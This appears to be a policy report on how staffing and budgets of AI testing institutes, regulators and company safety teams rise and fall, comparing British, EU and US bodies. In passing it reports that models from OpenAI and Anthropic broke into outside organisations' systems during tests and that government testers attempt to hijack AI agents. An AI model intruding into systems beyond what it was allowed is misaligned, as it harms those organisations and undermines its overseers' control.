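# How the staffing of AI regulators and company safety teams grows, is cut and recovers

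## What AI regulators and safety teams are, and how their staffing is measured

Government offices test or regulate the most capable AI models, the large trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build these models also have their own safety teams. Both kinds of group try to limit the harm that AI systems can do. Most are new, and small compared with the AI industry, and all depend on funding that others can withdraw. Their staffing tends to jump after a public alarm. Several have since shrunk, merged or closed, and some have grown back. American agencies for pollution, product safety, taxation and space flight went through similar swings decades earlier, and their records are long enough to show how such swings begin and what an agency loses in them.

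In this report, a staffing cycle means a rise, a fall and a renewed rise in the number of staff or in the work they can do. A cycle need not last a set time.

### Three kinds of body

An AI regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information from AI developers, order changes or impose fines. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is an example. Regulators need lawyers and policy officials as well as engineers. These staff usually read the documents companies must file, write follow-up questions, explain what a rule requires and draft guidance. Occasionally they build a case against a company. This takes many hours because the company can contest the decision in court with its own experts, so a count of cases greatly understates the work.

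Testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce, evaluate AI models but have no power to compel developers. Researchers and software engineers do most of the work. They write tasks to test whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or help a novice make a pathogen. They run these tasks on a model that a company has given them access to before release, try to bypass its safeguards with prompts, and report the results to the company and to ministers. Because companies cooperate voluntarily, a good part of the job is maintaining that cooperation.

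A safety team is a named group inside an AI company whose main work is reducing harm from the company's models. Its members train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them for dangerous abilities, watch for misuse and study how the networks work internally. They often see a model months before any outsider does, but their employer decides what they may publish and whether their findings will delay a product.

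Different people set the size of regulators, government testing institutes and company safety teams. For a regulator, a finance ministry or budget office trims the budget request, the legislature votes the money, and a minister or agency head chooses which posts to fill. A testing institute inside a government department usually has less protection, because the minister can often create, rename or merge it without a new law. In a company, the chief executive can set the size of the safety team in a day, subject only to the board, and need not publish staff numbers before or after.

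### From a promise to a person in post

Reports about these bodies often confuse five quantities. Money promised is the amount announced in a speech or press release, often spread over several years. Money authorised is what a law permits the government to spend on a purpose. Money appropriated is what the legislature provides, usually for one year. (The distinction between authorisation and appropriation is American. Other countries divide the process differently, but all have a gap between planning to spend money and voting to provide it.) Posts approved are the jobs the body has permission to fill. People in post are those who work there on a given date, and their number is the headcount.

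An agency's budget does not by itself determine how many posts it has, because the US Congress can cap the number of employees however much money it appropriates. *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast, 1978), a study of how Congress steers agencies through their budgets, lists such caps alongside earmarking funds for a single project and denying all funds to an activity that legislators dislike.

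An invented testing institute shows how much announced funding and actual staffing can differ. Each employee costs $200,000 a year, so an appropriation of $16 million pays for 80 posts, and the institute has filled 72 of them by December. The next year a minister announces that its funding will double. The legislature authorises part of the increase but appropriates the same $16 million and earmarks $3 million of it for computing equipment. Pay rises by 4 per cent. The remaining $13 million now covers 62 posts, and a hiring freeze prevents the institute from replacing staff who leave.

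| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Money promised | $20 million | $40 million |
| Money authorised | $20 million | $30 million |
| Money appropriated | $16 million | $16 million |
| Posts approved | 80 | 62 |
| People in post in December | 72 | 58 |

The minister can truthfully say the commitment has doubled, and a journalist who counts desks can truthfully report a fall of a fifth, because they are using different measures. A comparison between years or between bodies is meaningful only if it uses the same measure throughout.

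Even the figure in the bottom row depends on how staff are counted. Full-time equivalent (FTE) counts part-timers as fractions, so if 12 of the 58 work half-time, the institute has 52 FTE. Some bodies include contractors and staff on loan from elsewhere, and others don't. If a company moves its safety researchers into product groups, the safety team's headcount falls to zero even though no one has lost a job.

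### Why headcount is not capacity

Capacity is the amount of work a body can do to the required standard. It depends on headcount, skill, experience, equipment, access to the models and the authority to act on findings. A testing institute with forty good engineers but no early access to models can do little testing before release. Attrition, the loss of staff through resignation, retirement or expiring contracts, can lower capacity even if headcount stays the same, when novices replace experienced staff.

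The kind of staff an agency has matters as much as their number, and Weingast gives a legal reason. American courts will uphold an agency's ruling if "substantial evidence" supports it. This is a weak test, because a reasonable person only has to be able to defend the ruling, even if most of the evidence points the other way. An agency that sides with a regulated firm can use the evidence the firm has already prepared, but an agency that wants to rule against the firm, for the benefit of people who sent no lawyers, needs researchers to produce its own. Congress can therefore make an agency dependent on the industry by keeping its research budget small, without changing its powers or total size.

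In Weingast's illustrative budget of $39.2 million, enforcement takes $27.6 million and regulatory research $2.7 million, about 7 per cent. If the research money moved to inspections, the total would stay the same and the agency could still enforce existing rules, but it could hardly write new ones that would survive a challenge. Funding inspectors generously but spending little on their training has a similar effect, because half-trained inspectors can enforce only the simplest rules. Weingast therefore separates across-the-board cuts, which change the scale of an agency and may reflect only a tight budget, from cuts to particular programmes, which change what it does. The argument rests on American administrative law, but its core applies well enough to AI, because a regulator that cannot test a model itself has to take the developer's word for what the model does.

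Staffing should also be compared with workload. If a testing institute's headcount grows by 20 per cent while the number of models it ought to test doubles, it has 40 per cent fewer people per model. The pace of release matters too, since a test that takes six weeks is of little use to a company that releases a model in four. Software that writes and runs tests can let a smaller team do as much as a larger one, so a team's capacity cannot be judged from headcount alone. Better measures are outputs, such as how many models a body tested before release and how many of its recommendations were adopted, but few bodies publish them.

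### Four accounts of why staffing rises and falls

Political scientists and economists were debating the rise and decline of public bodies long before the debate included AI. Four of their accounts predict visibly different patterns.

The economist Anthony Downs described the "issue-attention cycle" in a 1972 essay on the environment, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. A problem exists for years while only experts worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that government can fix the problem quickly. People gradually learn what a solution would require, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Some become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and another issue takes over. But the institutions that government founded during the excitement "almost always persist", and the issue keeps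 more attention than it had before the alarm. If staffing follows this cycle, it should climb steeply soon after the alarm, then stall or decline slowly to a level above where it started.

Downs thought that only some issues go this way. These mostly hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not very exciting in themselves. AI fits the second condition fairly well but the third rather badly.

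Downs's example of a lasting institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was created for the War on Poverty of the 1960s and still existed in 1972. Congress replaced it in January 1975 and ended its successor in October 1981, according to the notes to the US Code that CustomsMobile carries. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) offers a better test, based on 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Organisational activity had a clear peak decade in almost every policy area. In the five areas where the comparison worked best, activity averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs. Public concern and organisational activity peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve areas, and in four more organisational activity peaked a decade later.

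Their data also complicate the picture of decline, because after a burst of foundings the usual event was the replacement of one body by another with similar work. In commerce, replacements made up 38 per cent of events in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood put some of this down to haste, since governments that set up many bodies at once make mistakes, which they later correct by reorganising. The study's weakness here is that it counts organisations, not employees, so it would miss an office that kept its name but lost half its staff.

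Marver Bernstein, a political scientist, had proposed a bleaker sequence in 1955. He argued that regulatory commissions pass through gestation, youth, a maturity in which they lose vigour, and an old age of "debility and decline". The reform movement that won the agency disperses, leaving the regulated industry as the only group that still pays attention. Weingast derives a budget forecast from this, in which an agency first has adequate money for analysis, then declines constantly and never recovers. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, objects that the life-cycle image is misleading because it suggests that agencies weaken from within as bodies do, when Bernstein was describing capture, the takeover of an agency by the firms it regulates. Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, also found evidence against the ageing part of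 the theory. They followed eight agencies over their whole lifetimes and found that older ones did not necessarily lose political support, and became neither more captured nor more rigid. Bernstein's account also applies poorly to a company's safety team, which works for the firm from its first day.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave a third account, punctuated equilibrium, in the 1990s. It holds that governments ignore most new information most of the time, so policy barely changes, and then overreact when pressure breaks through. In *A general empirical law of public budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) looked for this pattern in the yearly budget changes of many Western democracies. They found a great many tiny changes and occasional very large ones, in parliamentary and presidential systems and at different levels of government. They described the distribution as a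 power function, a curve on which extreme changes are much more common than on a bell curve. In 2020, Jones, Matthias Fatke and Christian Breunig warned about how researchers identify such curves. PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises their warning, which concerns the exact mathematical form of the distribution. The looser claim that budgets usually change little and occasionally change a lot doesn't depend on that form. For an AI body, this claim predicts flat years and rare jumps, up or down, but not when the jumps will happen.

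The fourth account is political control. Elected officials decide what an agency can do by setting its budget and appointing the people who run it, and an appointee who leaves vacancies open can shrink an agency without any vote. In Weingast's version, the "political cycles" model, legislators look after whichever groups reward them at elections. When a mass movement fades, the agency drifts towards the industry; when voters care again, it revives. Weingast used the budgets of five regulatory fields (consumer products, workplace safety, trade, food and drugs, and nuclear power) to compare this model with Bernstein's theory and with the view that industries design agencies for themselves. The political model did best in every field except food and drugs, where none of the theories worked. Weingast rightly calls the results tentative, since they rest on only five cases, chosen because they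 were new or recently revived. Weingast also observes that legislators adjust budgets in small steps from an established base, so they have most influence in the years just after an agency's founding, while the base is still forming. This matters a good deal for AI bodies, because nearly all of them are young.

These accounts differ most clearly on regrowth. Bernstein's theory rules it out, while Downs's allows brief revivals of interest. Under punctuated equilibrium, a leap can happen at any time. Under political control, recovery depends on a change in who holds office or in what voters reward.

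There may also be no cycle. Staffing may change only in response to events at a particular body, such as an election, a scandal or the resignation of a sympathetic executive, and these events may be unrelated. Three years of AI data are too few to rule this out, and Britain's institute, the oldest of the government testing institutes, dates only from November 2023. Suppose a body's headcount had an equal chance of rising or falling each year. Three yearly changes can come in eight orders, six of which include at least one change of direction. One of those six, up, down and up again, would count as a full staffing cycle. Among ten such bodies changing independently, the chance that at least one completes a cycle in three years is about 74 per cent. A researcher would need several complete cycles in the same body to establish a regular period, and only the older agencies have existed long enough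 for that.

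## Growth after public alarm: the British and European AI offices

According to published figures, Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office have only grown so far. They began within months of each other, after the same public alarm. Britain hired researchers quickly but gave them no legal powers, while the European Union put its office's powers into law and then struggled to hire. Comparing them shows, up to a point, how much of an office's growth comes from its legal mandate and how much from its money and hiring rules.

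Public alarm about AI grew without a disaster to set it off. ChatGPT drew a huge audience within weeks of its release in November 2022, and over the next few months prominent AI researchers warned that later systems could be far more dangerous. In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. That November, around an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into a lasting body, the AI Safety Institute. In December EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which sets duties for AI developers and makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, those that can do many kinds of task. The Commission launched its AI Office in 2024.

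### How Britain hired quickly

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that the British institute could pay more than comparable civil service posts normally did. It could also recruit abroad. The civil service opens most posts only to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and to some other Europeans already settled in the country, but the institute told applicants that it could take nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Hogarth told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like "great startups within government".

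These freedoms were administrative choices. Parliament passed no law to create the institute, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described in June 2025 as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). As a division of a ministry, it had no legal existence of its own, so ministers could grant it exceptions and withdraw them without legislation.

Well-known people joined the institute early, which presumably made it easier to hire others. Geoffrey Irving came from the AI company DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The institute could also offer researchers work that few other public employers could. The AI Security Institute's website lists access to companies' models before release and priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

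The institute apparently had more than 150 staff by December 2024, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), an article by a German member of the European Parliament who wanted the EU to catch up. In August 2025 the institute reported around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. The rest worked on policy, strategy and operations, and some had come from the prime minister's office or the national security agencies. In June 2026 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff on its website. If the figures are comparable, the technical team grew by at least a tenth in ten months, much more slowly than when it grew from nothing to about 90 in about two years.

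Access to models depends on the companies' consent. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) records that in April 2026 the institute tested Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic had its own reasons to cooperate, since the model had found serious flaws in widely used software and governments could help get them fixed. A company is less likely to consent when it expects bad results.

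### A flat budget, then a jump

In its June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets several years ahead, the government gave the institute £240 million for the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30. According to the yearly figures DSIT (2025) published that October, this is £60 million a year, down from £66 million in 2025/26. A footnote describes the £240 million as money to maintain current operations.

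The settlement therefore cut the budget by 9 per cent in cash terms and then froze it. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16 per cent less than £66 million did in 2025/26. Under the same plans, the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, more than doubles from £184 million to £400 million. But DSIT described its figures as a guide and kept the right to move money between programmes and years.

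In June 2026 the institute's website still gave its budget as £66 million per financial year, although the planned budget had dropped to £60 million. An opinion article in Mint repeated the older figure that September. Either budget is large for the field, since Mint puts that of the institute's American equivalent at $10 million a year.

Up to this point, funding had followed Anthony Downs's account of public attention fairly closely, rising steeply after the alarm and then levelling off well above where it started. A second alarm ended the plateau. Over the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, and on 24 October the government promised the institute an additional £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to those incidents. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor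 unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money is for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards.

In its entry for the institute, HM Treasury does not say which years the £120 million covers, although it gives another programme in the same announcement £10 million "per year". Spread over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, the money would raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million, an increase of two-thirds. If it also had to cover 2026/27, the annual budget would be £90 million. In either case, hiring people with the money will take time.

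According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the same Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. It also provided £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Both will presumably want specialists similar to the institute's, so some of the people the institute needs may work there instead.

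techUK, the trade body for British technology firms, says in *Budget Bytes* that it had asked for more funding for the institute before the Budget. This could be a warning sign under Marver Bernstein's theory, in which a regulated industry becomes an agency's most attentive supporter, although the institute regulates nobody. Companies gain expertise and international credibility from it at no legal risk, and it is unclear whether they would lobby for it as warmly if it could fine them.

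### A new name, a new ministry and no new powers

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in the department were handling. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office.

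Kyle also wrote that harm might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and the institute continued to study whether AI systems behave as intended and how people can control them. Critics could still reasonably see the new name as a retreat from safety. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by the institute's director, describes the remit as clearer and more focused. The renaming narrowed what the institute works on, but the figures show no sign that it reduced the staff, which seems to have kept growing through 2025.

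A larger change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* presents this as a way to drive AI strategy from the centre of government, with a new AI taskforce and an adviser to the prime minister. The government also gave the AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings. Being closer to the prime minister may well help an institute that depends on ministers' favour.

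The case against the move is mostly about disruption. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, argues that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new computer systems, the alignment of civil servants' salaries and lost productivity. Dunlop concedes that DSIT lacked clout at first, but argues that it had just got through a difficult start when the government dismantled it. Aligning salaries could be a particular problem for the AI Security Institute, which relies on paying more than the rest of the civil service to recruit staff, because merging pay systems could lead officials to question that exception.

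Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko predicted in the Lords that the reorganisation would take 12 months, which he equated to three generations of the most advanced models. There is little evidence so far about the effect on the institute's work. One small indication is *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's new director, Henry de Zoete, in which Byrne (2026) complained that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and had waited almost two months for an answer. The delay is consistent with disruption from the move, but also with an ordinary scheduling problem.

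Neither change gave the institute any power over companies. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Another minister gave a similar answer in October when asked about binding regulatory functions (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Neither minister committed to giving the institute such powers.

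Pressure for statutory requirements has grown. In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach needed review. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the exchange. More testers would not have solved this problem without a power to order corrections. After the summer's break-ins, the chair of another Commons committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. The question appears in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

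### Why the European office grew slowly

The European office has had the opposite problem. It had a law to enforce from the beginning, which gives it well over 100 responsibilities by Transformer's count, but it has had too few staff to carry them out.

Published staff counts for the European AI Office cover different parts of it and are easy to confuse. The early counts come from Voss and Transformer. The mid-2026 count comes from a Commission answer to the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, both from around the start of enforcement, give figures for individual units.

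| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 85 | whole office | Voss |
| December 2024 | about 30 | staff implementing the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | whole office | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | more than 140 | whole office | Pisonero Hernández |
| Mid-2026 | more than 40 | AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | 36 | unit that evaluates advanced models | Stan |
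| Around 1 August 2026 | 71 | safety unit and compliance unit together | Politis |
| During 2027 | about 40 | further posts expected in those two units | Politis |

The whole office grew by about two-thirds in the eighteen months to mid-2026. Stan's figure of 36 and the Commission's "over 40" appear to describe the same unit. A few departures could explain the difference, or one figure may include people the other omits, such as staff on loan.

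In 2024 Voss complained that Britain had five times the EU's capacity for overseeing AI. That ratio was too high because it compared the British institute's entire headcount, including administrators, with only the European staff who worked on the Act, but the underlying point was sound. The Commission had promised 80 additional staff for the Act in December 2023, and Voss noted that the office's staff also had other tasks, such as international coordination and AI for social good. Voss wanted more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. Seven months later the two units had 71. If the Commission fills all 40 of the new posts in 2027 and nobody leaves, they will have about 111.

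Pay is one obstacle to hiring at the European AI Office, which advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, when technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. The British institute couldn't match those companies either, but it could pay above the usual rates, whereas the Commission's pay scales leave managers little discretion.

The Commission also hires only EU citizens, and András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, told Transformer of an unwritten wish to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that the pool of European AI specialists is very small, and that many of them leave for the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Together, these conditions leave few candidates, some of whom accept other jobs during the several months that hiring takes. At least two of the office's staff moved to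 the British institute in 2025, although the office had earlier recruited one of the institute's researchers for its safety unit.

Senior posts were especially slow to fill. The safety unit still had no head in the autumn of 2025. Applications for lead scientific adviser, whose job includes evaluating models, closed in December 2024, but the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, became public only around the time enforcement began in the summer of 2026. The office therefore had no lead scientific adviser for about a year and a half, including the whole first year that the rules for general-purpose models were in force.

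### What the office did with its powers

Enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the European AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

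Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, links the 30-odd companies to safety measures instead, and notes that they included Chinese firms. It adds that a request is neither a finding of wrongdoing nor a penalty.

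The EU AI Office sent some requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), drawing on reporting by Euronews, says the office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. But legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, so the office may need to win a legal argument before it can rely on its power.

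A request for information also takes less work than the office's other tools. The office can ask for documents by a deadline and fine a company that ignores the request or gives misleading answers, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, then order corrective measures, and in serious cases restrict the model's availability in the EU. These later steps need many more specialists than a request does. Even reading the replies is a lot of work for units of this size. If 36 of the 71 staff were in the safety unit, the compliance unit had about 35, or roughly one for each company in the larger set of requests.

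The Commission gets some help from outside the office. A panel of 60 independent experts advises it, and the EU's cybersecurity agency provides technical support. Anthropic offered that agency access to Mythos. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two channels the office has opened, one through which employees of AI companies can report problems anonymously and another for businesses that build products on someone else's model. Insiders' reports can save investigators months of searching, though someone has to read and check them.

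The EU can now demand access to advanced models. In September 2026, however, the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Britain has had a working laboratory for years but still has to ask for access to models.

### Mandate, money or hiring freedom

Freedom to hire seems to explain why Britain's institute grew faster than the EU's office. A legal mandate does not, since by August 2025 the institute had around 250 people and no law to enforce, while the EU office had about half as many people, a major law and fixed deadlines. The European figures also contain direct evidence that hiring freedom matters. In the autumn of 2025 the EU office planned to recruit 35 more people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to at least 160. By mid-2026 the Commission was reporting "more than 140". Both the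 starting and finishing figures are rounded, and some new arrivals may have replaced people who left, but the office seems to have achieved less than half of its planned growth in about twice the time.

Hiring rules explain only part of the gap, however. If the office had filled all 35 posts on schedule, it would still have had about 90 fewer staff than the British institute, instead of about 125 fewer. Most of the gap therefore came from how many staff the two governments planned to hire, and those plans reflected their budgets. The British body began with £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million that Transformer gives for the AI Office. The Commission could evidently plan bigger teams, since by Voss's account Virkkunen promised 200 staff by the end of 2025 to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and that team recruits from within the same institution.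 Hiring rules may also have reduced the plans themselves, if managers asked for fewer posts because they knew they could not fill them, but this is hard to check.

Pay and citizenship rules probably matter most for technical staff. Most of the roughly 40 people in the European safety unit have technical backgrounds, while the British office has more than 100 technical staff. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced technology, pointed out that many of the British staff can concentrate entirely on advanced models because they have no regulations to administer. Comparing total headcounts therefore understates Britain's lead in testing, and does not account for the legal work, which only the European office does.

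The mandate contributed to growth later and more slowly. The Commission advertised the new posts for 2027 as the office's enforcement duties grew, and those duties will remain even if public interest fades. The posts are on contract, so the office will have to keep renewing contracts or replacing staff. A law should also make the European office harder to dismantle than a directorate that a prime minister can move in a day. The British institute has so far survived without that protection through two changes of prime minister, a change of governing party and the break-up of its department. The government that moved it promised it more money three months later.

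## Weakening an agency without abolishing it: the US AI testing centre

The American counterpart of Britain's institute began in the same month, after the same alarm, but has had a much harder time. It still exists, but three directors left between February 2025 and July 2026, the Trump administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of AI models, and Congress kept its annual funding at $10 million for three years. Almost none of this required a vote or a dismissal notice, so tracking only the centre's staff and budget would miss most of it.

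### One body, three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and technical standards. Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser. According to FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute’s director, CTO*, the institute's mandate was to develop guidelines, evaluate models and do fundamental research. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) lists five more senior appointments in April 2024. The best-known appointee was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who became head of AI safety.

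The institute existed by executive decision and had no law of its own, so the next administration could reshape it the same way. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office in January 2025, but the institute survived. That June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that officials presented the new name as a turn towards innovation and standards. By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". A bill now in Congress would give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

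The centre's work changed less than its name. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the bill, said the centre had kept "many of the same functions" under both presidents. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed the centre's work, which included tests of general abilities such as software engineering and mathematics, tests for dangerous uses in cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, and attempts to hijack AI agents. It also included rapid evaluations of Chinese models, which had become a priority. The centre's NIST web page adds a diplomatic task, an odd one for a safety-testing body, of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

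Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has made the main argument for the turn to standards, which is that the centre should concentrate on what NIST does well because good standards help a technology spread through many industries. NIST has a long record in standards. Standards also overlap with testing, since nobody can write a useful standard for a model's security without knowing how to measure it. But standards take years to agree on, while a test before release has to be finished in weeks, so a small staff cannot easily do both.

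The centre also gained access to more companies' models. Elon Musk's xAI was not among the companies that agreed to work with the institute in 2024. In 2026, the centre signed agreements with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft that cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### The mass dismissal that mostly did not happen

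In February 2025 Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and well over half the staff of the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor factories. The plan was part of a government-wide effort to dismiss probationary employees, who have usually been in their jobs for less than a year.

Cutting probationary staff hits new agencies hardest, whatever the intent. Most of the AI institute's staff were still on probation because the institute itself was so young, as Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. The institute could therefore have lost most of its staff in a cut that would have taken only the latest recruits from an older laboratory.

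Axios called the institute "gutted" before anyone had lost a job, and Meyer wrote that it seemed to be "effectively done for". Several advocacy groups condemned the cuts the same week. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy qualified his statement with "if confirmed" and argued that the savings would be trivial. His point about the savings was fair, since the institute's $10 million was less than 1 per cent of NIST's budget that year.

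In March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15 per cent of the number expected. Axios reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff. The other 31 worked elsewhere in NIST. A few of them could have been administrators at the AI institute, but the researchers who test models kept their jobs.

It is unclear why the number fell so far. Howard Lutnick may have intervened. He became commerce secretary just as the first reports appeared, and had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier. Alternatively, 497 may have been a count of everyone NIST could easily dismiss, and officials may never have decided to dismiss them all.

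The larger cut does not seem to have reduced the AI staff later by other means. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that approved posts in its laboratories fell by 8 per cent, from 2,675 in fiscal year 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, while posts for AI work rose from 81 to 93. (The US government's fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.)

Attrition probably did more than dismissal to shrink the laboratories. In 2025 they employed the equivalent of only 2,218 full-time staff, so about 17 per cent of their approved capacity was vacant on average. NIST expected to employ slightly more people in 2026 even after removing 225 posts, which suggests that most of those posts were vacant.

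Some people did leave the AI centre. Kelly announced her departure in early February 2025, before the dismissals, and the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) mentions departures without giving a number. Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026. The reports of early 2025 were therefore wrong about the outcome, but the threat was real. People with offers from AI companies could leave before knowing whether it would be carried out.

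### How many people work there

The budget submission gives the closest thing to an official headcount, but it covers all of NIST's AI work, not only the centre's. NIST reported 67 full-time equivalents in AI for 2025 and planned for 82 in 2026. The 2025 figure may not be a true count. Full-time equivalents came to about 83 per cent of posts in almost every NIST laboratory programme that year, so the budget office may have divided a total among programmes by formula.

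The centre's budget gives a rough estimate of its staff numbers. NIST puts the centre's base funding at $11 million, out of about $57 million for AI. Across its whole AI programme, NIST spends roughly $660,000 per full-time equivalent, including equipment, contracts and grants. At that rate, $11 million supports about 17 people. If the centre spent everything on pay and benefits, at the roughly $200,000 per person that NIST assumes for new AI posts, it could employ about 54. The true figure is probably between the two, plus any staff lent by other agencies or paid from separate funds.

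Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the British institute had "more than three times" the centre's staff. If Transformer used the institute's own total of about 250, the American centre would have fewer than about 83 people. This barely narrows the estimate, since all of NIST's AI work employs about that many. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* article that the Indian Express carried under that title, gave the British institute only "roughly 100 employees", apparently counting just the technical staff. If Transformer used that figure, the American centre would have fewer than about 33. A few dozen people is a reasonable estimate, but these figures don't support a more exact one.

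The published comparisons of funding also disagree. The Associated Press reported that the British budget was eight times the American one, while Transformer reported that it was almost six times. The *Times* article converts pounds at about $1.33. At that rate, Britain's planned £60 million for 2026/27 is $80 million, eight times the American centre's $10 million. The older British figure of £66 million is $88 million, almost six times the $15 million that Transformer counts for the American centre. The two outlets probably used different British budgets, and Transformer also counted a loan to the American centre that the Associated Press left out.

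### A flat budget and a loan

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* notes that the centre received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. If costs rose by 3 per cent a year, the 2026 funding bought almost 6 per cent less than the 2024 funding. Over the same period, AI companies released more models, and the models became harder to test.

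The explanatory statement for the 2026 appropriation, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, reserves "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, with "up to" $10 million of it for the centre. NIST could therefore in principle spend less than $10 million on the centre and still follow the instruction, though its own figure of $11 million suggests that it has not done so.

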